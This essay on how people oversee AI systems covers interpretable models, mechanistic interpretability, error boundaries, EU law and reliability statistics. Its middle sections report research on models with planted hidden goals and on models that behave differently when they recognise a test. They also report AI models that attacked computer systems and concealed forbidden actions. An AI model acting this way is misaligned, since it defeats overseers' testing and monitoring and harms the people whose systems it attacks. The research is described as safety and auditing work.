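### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by building models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that post hoc explanations of a black box model cannot be completely faithful to it. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which ones.

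Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age. Rudin and colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether people will reoffend. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An official can check the rules against someone's file and notice if a clerk has entered the wrong age.

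The pneumonia model supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, but inherently readable models are harder to build for scans and language, because a single pixel or word means little without its context. Google DeepMind sees some progress on such models, but no sign that the methods will become cheap enough to use for the most advanced systems.

Where making a model readable does reduce its accuracy, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" without assurance of some compensating benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a preference for accurate black boxes could also be lethal. Patients benefit only if doctors use the output well, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. For example, if a black box detects 95 of 100 treatable cases but doctors act on only 80% of its correct warnings,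 76 patients get treatment. A readable model that detects 90 cases would lead to treatment for 81 patients if doctors acted on 90% of its correct warnings.

Accuracy also matters less for some purposes than others. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then interpret themselves. Knowing why the tool picked out an area could be more useful to them than a slight gain in accuracy.

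These arguments show how a less accurate model could help more patients. Whether it does depends on how much better doctors use a model they can read, which only experiments can settle. The arguments also compare two models, so they give a hospital little reason to reject a well-tested black box if the alternative is no tool. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, likewise finds a compelling case only against black boxes that act autonomously, not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

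### Tendencies that have not yet appeared

A system may have a dangerous tendency that no test has triggered. The hope of finding such tendencies was part of the original case for mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues, in an early paper quoted by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), compared the research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it might even help researchers anticipate safety problems in powerful models not yet built.

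Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that evaluators examine how well developers understand their model and why training produced it. He thinks behavioural tests can show that a model is capable of something harmful, but are much less useful for showing whether it would try to do it, because a deceptive model could behave well throughout the tests.

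Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it was unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He imagined something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Researchers have tried this on models in which they had deliberately hidden a problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed could only send the model prompts. But the successful teams had the model's training data as well as access to its internals, so the experiment does not show how much looking inside helped. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Natural Language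 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave AI agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. These agents were better than agents without the tool at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data.

Of the four reasons for wanting mechanistic understanding, this is the hardest for a defender of track records to answer. More tests will help reveal a bleed detector's weaknesses because the detector does not respond to being tested, but a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass any number of them. So far, though, the clearest successes at finding hidden goals have involved goals that researchers planted, whereas an overseer of an ordinary system does not know whether there is anything to find.

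### Can anyone understand a large network?

The main objection to requiring mechanistic understanding is that it may be impossible for the largest networks. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles. A network may spread each concept across many neurons, and sparse autoencoders reproduce its internal activity with errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Systems that act as agents are even harder to understand because an explanation would have to cover their use of tools and the many steps they work through.

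Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites proofs that many ways of producing a concise and faithful explanation of a network are NP-hard or worse, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. These proofs concern the hardest cases, so real networks may be easier. Oh argues that approximate explanations can still advance science if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them, much as scientists learn from simplified models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that an approximation can help doctors understand how a system behaves.

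The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure in the field, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Others have become more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks arbitrarily pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools and a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activity are counted separately.

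Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders do not know whether the same methods work on companies' models whose designs are secret. To predict an output, researchers would also have to know how a vast number of neurons combine, not just what each one does. They usually infer what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it, so their explanation also rests on a kind of track record. It may be wrong about inputs unlike those they tried, where people most want mechanistic understanding.

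### Two research teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete explanation as its main goal before Cammarata's essay appeared. In December 2025 it announced that it would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with what ambitious interpretability research, including its own, had achieved, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. Newer models also showed hints of worrying behaviour, such as scheming, which researchers could now study directly.

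The team had also found it easy to mislead itself about its progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to make them reproduce a model's activity more accurately without knowing how much accuracy it needed or what that would let it do. When Anthropic's researchers later tried to stop a model from changing its behavior when it recognized a test, sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple adjustment based on one pair of contrasting prompts.

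Google DeepMind still considers complete explanation one of several approaches that might work. One reader objected that the new approach would discourage major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text look more promising.

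Lindsey's other reasons concern overseers' urgent needs. AI models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what drove those decisions. Models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

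Both teams still look inside models, but complete understanding is no longer their main goal. A more modest claim remains, that for some systems the people responsible need white-box evidence as well as a track record. This applies most clearly to models that might behave well only during tests, or whose written reasoning leaves out what drives their decisions. Such evidence is needed mainly by developers, investigators and outside evaluators, who have the access and training to use it.

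Partial understanding is also more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a monitor detects internal activity that researchers have linked to deception, an overseer has good reason to investigate or stop the system. If the monitor detects nothing, the system may be safe, or there may be a problem in a part of the network that nobody understands.

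## The case for knowing where a system fails, with different knowledge for different roles

The radiologist with the bleed detector has to decide what to do about the scan in front of her. She seldom has to judge whether the tool is good in general or work out why its network gave a particular score. According to a third view of oversight, she therefore needs to know when the tool errs and what to do when it might be erring. She cannot learn this from its overall success rate, which is too coarse. A full causal account of the network would contain far more than she could use, and much of it would concern things she could not see in a scan. A developer or a regulator makes other decisions about the same tool, so each needs different knowledge.

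### Performance, process and purpose

Psychologists and engineers studied a similar problem with autopilots and automated factories long before neural networks became common. Lee and See review that research in *Trust in automation* (2004). They observe that trust guides people's reliance on a machine they cannot completely understand, and that trust can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

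Knowing what a system was designed for can be enough to reject its output. If a hospital sends a child's scan to a tool designed for adults, the radiologist can set the output aside without knowing how well the tool performs on children or how its network would process a smaller skull.

Lee and See also want trust to differ between the parts of a machine and to change as conditions change. They report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced people's trust more than a large, constant one. People also kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This fits the third view, because an operator can work around a known fault. However, it shows only that people were willing to rely on such machines. Later experiments on error boundaries directly measured whether people relied on them at the right times.

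Lee and See give some weight to knowledge of how a machine works. They advise designers to show intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if people can tell when to trust it. But most of the experiments they review used simplified simulations, such as a pasteurisation plant with automatic pumps. An operator can make sense of a pump's target flow rate, but a neural network's intermediate results are mostly long lists of numbers.

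### Knowing enough to act

Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access, one of their conditions for effective oversight, as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The overseer should understand what the system is doing, what risks it poses, how she can intervene and what effect each intervention would have. Sometimes she also needs to understand social norms, for instance to recognise that a hiring system has treated an applicant unfairly.

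Suppose the tool flags a blurred scan at three in the morning. To have epistemic access, the radiologist needs to know that the tool can mistake movement for blood, that she can ask for another scan, and how dangerous a delay would be for this patient. An engineer who knew every weight in the network but none of these things would lack that access. Even the radiologist who knew them might lack it if she was exhausted or had only a few seconds to respond. Sterz and colleagues add that people who see a system's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is to show the overseer the answer only after she has made up her own mind.

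The word "sufficient" in the definition is deliberately vague, because some situations demand more knowledge than others. This brings the definition close to the truism that overseers know enough when they know enough to reduce the risk. It is still useful in the dispute about mechanism, because anyone who thinks the radiologist must understand the network has to name a decision she would get wrong without that understanding.

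A system can also help by showing when it is unsure. In conformal prediction, a classifier gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system can proceed alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people and a system together were more accurate on certain tasks when the person chose only from the set. The person doesn't need to know how the system works internally. But the 95% is an average over cases like those the developers used to set up the system, so someone must notice if the cases change.

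### One tool, three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers watch individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain, redesign or suspend the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. One person may have several of these roles, as when a radiologist overrides a flag and then reports a run of similar errors.

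A radiologist overseeing a head-scan tool in real time must be able to read scans well herself, know what the tool is for and where it performs badly, and recognise its typical mistakes under time pressure. She can often make sense of these mistakes from what she knows about scans. For example, calcified tissue causes false alarms, presumably because it looks bright on a CT scan, as fresh blood does. She therefore has reason to be wary of other bright material, such as contrast dye from an earlier procedure, even if nobody has warned her. Her guess may be wrong, since a network doesn't necessarily confuse the same things a person would, but acting on it only means taking a second look at the scan.

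A developer or safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time, needs data from many scans. In the British audit of qER, the tool flagged about 125 scans per thousand. If the rate at one hospital rose to 180, a radiologist who reads 30 scans in a shift would see five or six flags instead of about four, and would have no reason to suspect a change. Someone who counted the flags on 1,000 scans would notice, because chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 20.

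The count would not show whether the extra flags were right. To find out, the safety officer needs radiologists to re-read a sample of scans, and needs to know whether the hospital has recently changed its software, scanners or procedures. Gaube and colleagues also suggest watching for clusters of overrides, unusual processing times and complaints to the IT department. They warn that averages can hide errors that matter to patients.

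The compliance officer needs to know which uses the regulator has approved, what performance the maker promised, which version the hospital runs and whether staff report harm properly. A hospital that used the tool on children without approval could be breaking the rules even if the tool worked well on them. At the Danish hospital, specificity was far below the figure reported at clearance. An officer who compared the two figures could have demanded an explanation without looking at any scans. But Gaube and colleagues caution that official criteria may lack clinical detail and regulation may lag behind practice.

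None of these people needs to know how the network computes its score. In Gaube and colleagues' other examples, some overseers need to know more about how the system works. In automated insulin delivery, a pump adjusts the dose for a person with diabetes, who watches for worrying glucose trends and physical symptoms. The systemic overseers also look at the algorithm's intermediate states, such as the limits on its doses, to see why it made an adjustment. In air traffic control, engineers trace controllers' complaints to their causes, and developers study records of the computation. Dividing the work this way still requires some knowledge of the mechanism, but assigns it to specialists. They can gain that knowledge more easily when designers wrote the system's formulas than when a network learned its own.

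### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the law as of July 2026, requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, remember that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs, and interpret those outputs correctly. Overseers must also be able to override an output and stop the system safely. Providers must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

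Understanding a system's limitations largely means knowing its error boundary. Sterz and colleagues likewise do not read the Article as necessarily requiring overseers to know every detail of the system. They criticise it for leaving out the system's inputs, which can matter as much as the outputs. A radiologist who does not know that the tool receives only thick slices may misread the absence of a flag.

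Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 13*, providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's characteristics, limitations, performance and remaining risks. The version that lawmakers adopted in 2024 requires these instructions to include known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques for meeting several of these duties, but many such techniques produce post hoc explanations.

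Neither Article requires a causal account of a system's internal computation. A provider could satisfy much of both with a well-documented error boundary and a device model. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties, does mention enabling deployers to understand how a system works. This more naturally refers to a device model than to mechanistic understanding, which even the makers of a large neural network could not supply.

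These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July EU lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would normally apply to a bleed detector because it is a medical device. According to the Danish Standards article *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines first. Sterz and colleagues had warned that such standards might not hold up in court, because judges will still have to decide whether a given form of oversight is effective.

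### Checking the answer itself

An overseer can sometimes manage without knowing a system's record or its mechanism, because she can check its answer directly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months, but the communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

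The people who certified the proof had to trust the checking program. They also had to confirm that the statement it checked was the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Both require understanding, but a formal statement and a checking program that people wrote are much easier to understand than a large neural network. The certifiers did not need to know how often Claude's proofs were right or what happened inside its network.

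Checking a system's answers works best when an answer is far easier to check than to find, people agree on what makes it correct, and there is time to check before anyone acts on it. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, or look through a timetable for clashes. A person with an insulin pump can prick a finger to test whether the sensor's glucose reading is right. Tests of a computer program give weaker assurance because they cover only the situations someone thought of.

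Many overseers can check some outputs much more easily than others. Some explanations help mainly by making an answer quicker to verify, and qER's outline does the same for a flagged scan by showing the radiologist where to look. When qER flags nothing, she has to search the whole scan. In the British audit, reviewers could find all the false alarms by checking 165 flagged scans, but they had to read 1,150 unflagged ones to find 16 missed bleeds. Radiologists who read every scan can catch both kinds of error, but the tool then saves them little reading time.

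Other outputs have to be used before anyone can check them. A doctor must decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient before the patient's predicted risk of death can be verified. When a system takes actions, a correct final answer also does not rule out that it did something harmful along the way. A proof can be valid even if the system broke into someone's computer while working on it.

European law requires people to check the results of some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

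### Borrowing a specialist's understanding

A front-line overseer can use a specialist's understanding if the specialist can turn it into an instruction she can follow. Suppose an engineer discovers that a bleed detector has been responding to a faint pattern left by one make of scanner. The radiologist only needs to know to ignore the tool on scans from the hospital's new machine until someone has retested the tool. She can help the engineer in return by reporting strange errors the engineer would otherwise never hear about.

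But if the pattern appeared on only some scans and nobody could see it, the instruction would be useless. The engineer would have to build a warning into the software or withdraw the tool. The radiologist may also face an urgent decision when no engineer is available. And an update to the tool can make last month's advice wrong.

She also has to judge whether the specialist is right. Lee and See use the term "meta trust" for confidence that another person's trust in a machine is appropriate. They describe research in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted this effect. An overseer can therefore pick up false beliefs from other people as well as true ones. Training and regulation offer some protection, and they are why people trust engineers they have never met. Dividing the work can also leave gaps. In a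 hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

There may be nobody who fully understands a large neural network. The radiologist relies on the safety officer, who relies on the developer, who relies on tests. Between them they may know the tool's behaviour in great detail, and this can be enough to deal with faults that someone has already seen or thought to test for. It helps less with a new kind of fault, which they may recognise only after it has done damage. If the first failure could be catastrophic, knowledge of past failures is not enough. The people responsible would need a way to check outputs before acting on them, or white-box evidence strong enough to rule out the danger. Otherwise, they would have to decide not to use the system.

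Where failures are less severe, a fallback can limit the damage. Many air traffic control organisations keep basic backup systems that can bring every aircraft down safely if the main system becomes unusable. A hospital can go back to radiologists reading scans without the tool, provided they still read them well. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Radiologists' ability to read scans is especially valuable because it does not depend on what the tool's maker knows.

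## How much a clean record can prove

If a bleed detector has read 1,000 scans without a mistake, its overseers still don't know how often it will fail, but they can calculate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that record. This rate is often higher than people expect, and it applies to future scans only if the tool and the kind of scan it receives stay the same.

### The rule of three

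Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, so that failure on one does not make failure on another more or less likely, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

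*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

After 1,000 clean runs, the system might still fail 3 times in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. Even that may be too little for a system that people use ten million times a day:

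| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Average failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Such a system would complete 30 million runs in three days, but those runs would test it on the public. To show that it fails less than once a year on average, its overseers would have to watch it run for three years without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 in 1,000.

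Only cases that could have exposed a fault count towards *n*. The British audit of qER covered 1,315 scans, but only 112 showed a bleed, so *n* for missed bleeds is 112. Even if the tool had found all 112, it might still miss nearly 3% of bleeds in the long run.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

An overseer may prefer to know how likely the system is to run for the next month without failing. To calculate this, she needs a prior, her opinion about the failure rate before she sees the record. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated this probability for someone who starts with no knowledge of that rate.

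Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. Its chance of surviving *t* hours is then exp(−*λt*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by treating every possible value of *λ* as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, high values become less plausible, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the new distribution of *λ* is *T* exp(−*λT*). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of exp(−*λt*) over this distribution:

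∫ exp(−*λt*) × *T* exp(−*λT*) d*λ* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The integral runs over all values of *λ* from zero upwards. If *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. Under American aviation rules, critical aircraft systems should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Someone who knew nothing else about a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure to believe it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

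Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since people usually know something about a system before they test it. The result is consistent with the rule of three, because under the same prior the probability that *λ* is above 3/*T* is exp(−3), or about 5%.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

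Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, programmers removed six bugs and the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1%. The target was about 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain take longer to find.

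These figures are for flight software, which handles about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could meet the same target in about 1.3 years for a system that received one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. A bleed detector has some of this advantage, because a hospital can quickly run years of stored scans through it. But someone has to establish the right answer for each scan, which usually takes much longer than running the tool. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the marking of its results can be trusted.

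### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Road deaths are rare enough to create the same difficulty. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used this rate to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

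The required test distance grows once the cars have killed someone. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would require more than 11 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994, American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

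Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called one of these calculations silly. Driving 8.8 billion miles would take 100 cars 400 years, but 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could show that a car was safe before its mass release. A large fleet can provide that evidence only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

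Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for cars that never killed anyone. The cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

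The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a modest difference would be impossible to detect. The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, whereas Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

The injury figures come from Waymo, but independent researchers also find fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million miles, that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Even counting the crashes took judgement. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every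 qualifying crash, and that the researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records.

### Cases that fail together

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that neither the conditions nor the system changes. Strigini agrees with a colleague that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that the evidence could not support even under these assumptions is certainly too optimistic in practice.

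Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions made by rewording 50 originals. If the chatbot tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the developer learns little more than the 50 originals would have shown. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record is then closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

The same problem affects backups. If two tools each miss one bleed in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bleed only once in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one tool misses a very small bleed, the second tool is more likely to miss it too, and perhaps so is the radiologist.

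### Conditions that change

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same. Hatherley describes how easily this happens in medicine. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts reach the model in a new format. Wealthier people may move into a poor neighbourhood and change the local pattern of disease. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, and many more people then come in to ask whether they have it too.

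Suppose the bleed detector has read 3,000 scans without error, which limits its failure rate to 1 in 1,000. The hospital then buys a new scanner and uses it for 5% of its patients. The tool could fail on every scan from the new machine and still have a perfect record on the old one, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high as before.

Bridge engineers can leave a margin for conditions worse than they expect. If a bridge holds under twice its normal load, they can be confident that it will carry lighter lorries. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than on too much of any one thing. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Test results are an even weaker guide to how a model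 will behave in use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Reliable for whom, and at which hospital?

Even if nothing changes, an overseer has to decide which past cases are relevant to the one in front of her. Suppose the radiologist's next patient is an 80-year-old man who had brain surgery last year. The tool has read 3,000 scans without error. Of these, 300 came from her hospital, including 30 from patients with recent brain surgery. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for the whole collection, 1% for her hospital, and nearly 10% for its patients with recent brain surgery. All three limits are correct, and the patient belongs to all three groups.

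Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases, so the radiologist learns less from it. Reliabilists appeal to a propensity to be right across an appropriate range of cases, but somebody still has to choose the range. Because of the reference class problem, Hatherley doubts that people can always tell whether a doctor or an AI system is more reliable.

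Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The cars' rates were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 such crashes per million miles. Most of the difference came from the human drivers, who had 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

In Atlanta, Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Anyone who believes the cars are safer in Atlanta is therefore relying mainly on their record elsewhere, and assuming that Atlanta's roads don't differ in any way that matters.

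### Updates

Developers often retrain the model when conditions change, which breaks the remaining assumption, that the system stays the same. Strictly, the count of clean runs then returns to zero. If a hospital uses a tool 10,000 times a month and its maker updates it every month, no version gets more than 10,000 runs. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore never falls below 3 in 10,000, even after ten years without a failure.

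This would be too strict if updates only removed errors, but they can also add them. Littlewood and Strigini describe large programs that reached a point where the next repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Updates to neural networks can be especially unpredictable. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes lowered accuracy, and changing only the order of the data produced a substantially different model.

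Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. For example, a doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. She cannot assume that the newer one is better. If two hospitals update their copies separately, she may also get different diagnoses for the same symptoms at each hospital on the same day. An explanation of how the current version reached its answer would not show her what had changed.

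Even an update that makes the system more accurate can do harm. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or pay to have the right answer computed. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing overall. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answers would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for instance on blue squares.

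After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the new version made no errors on objects that the old one had got right. It might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These workers did better than before. For a second group, the new version failed on some objects that the old one had got right. These workers went on trusting it where it was now wrong, so their results fell below those of workers who had kept the less accurate Marvin. The second group recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors, but in a hospital, patients would be harmed while staff were learning it.

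Real models can change just as much. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 patients' records, then trained another on 5,000. The second was clearly better overall, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.68, but it was wrong on 60% of the cases that the first had got right. Penalising new errors during training often avoided many of them with little loss of accuracy, though avoiding nearly all of them reduced accuracy more. A maker who reports only the new success rate doesn't tell experienced users what they most need to know, which is where the new model fails on cases the old one got right.

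### What knowledge of mechanism adds

Understanding how a system works can give an overseer a better prior and grounds for applying old results to new conditions, though it doesn't add clean runs to the system's record.

The prior matters most when the target is far beyond what anyone can test. Littlewood and Strigini imagine someone who wants to give a system an even chance of running for a million hours, after seeing it run for 1,000 without failing. If she started from ignorance, she could give it only about a 0.1% chance. In one of their examples, she reaches 50% because she already gave it a 46% chance before the test. Her confidence after the test equals her confidence before it, divided by the chance she gave the system of passing. She was already 92% sure that it would survive 1,000 hours, so the test added only four percentage points to her confidence.

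Confidence in a product's reliability might come from the methods that its developers used. But if a team's last eight products were all highly reliable, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will be too is 90%, from the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes. This estimate also assumes that the ninth product resembles the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

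A causal account of the system could support a stronger prior, but only if the account is very likely to be right. Suppose an engineer studies a network and concludes that it fails less than once in a million cases. If there is a 1% chance that she has misunderstood it, and it would then fail once in 1,000 cases, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, ten times the limit she claimed. To justify a claim like hers, researchers would have to show how often similar explanations had led to correct predictions on cases nobody had tried. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even for formal proofs about software, nobody counted how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

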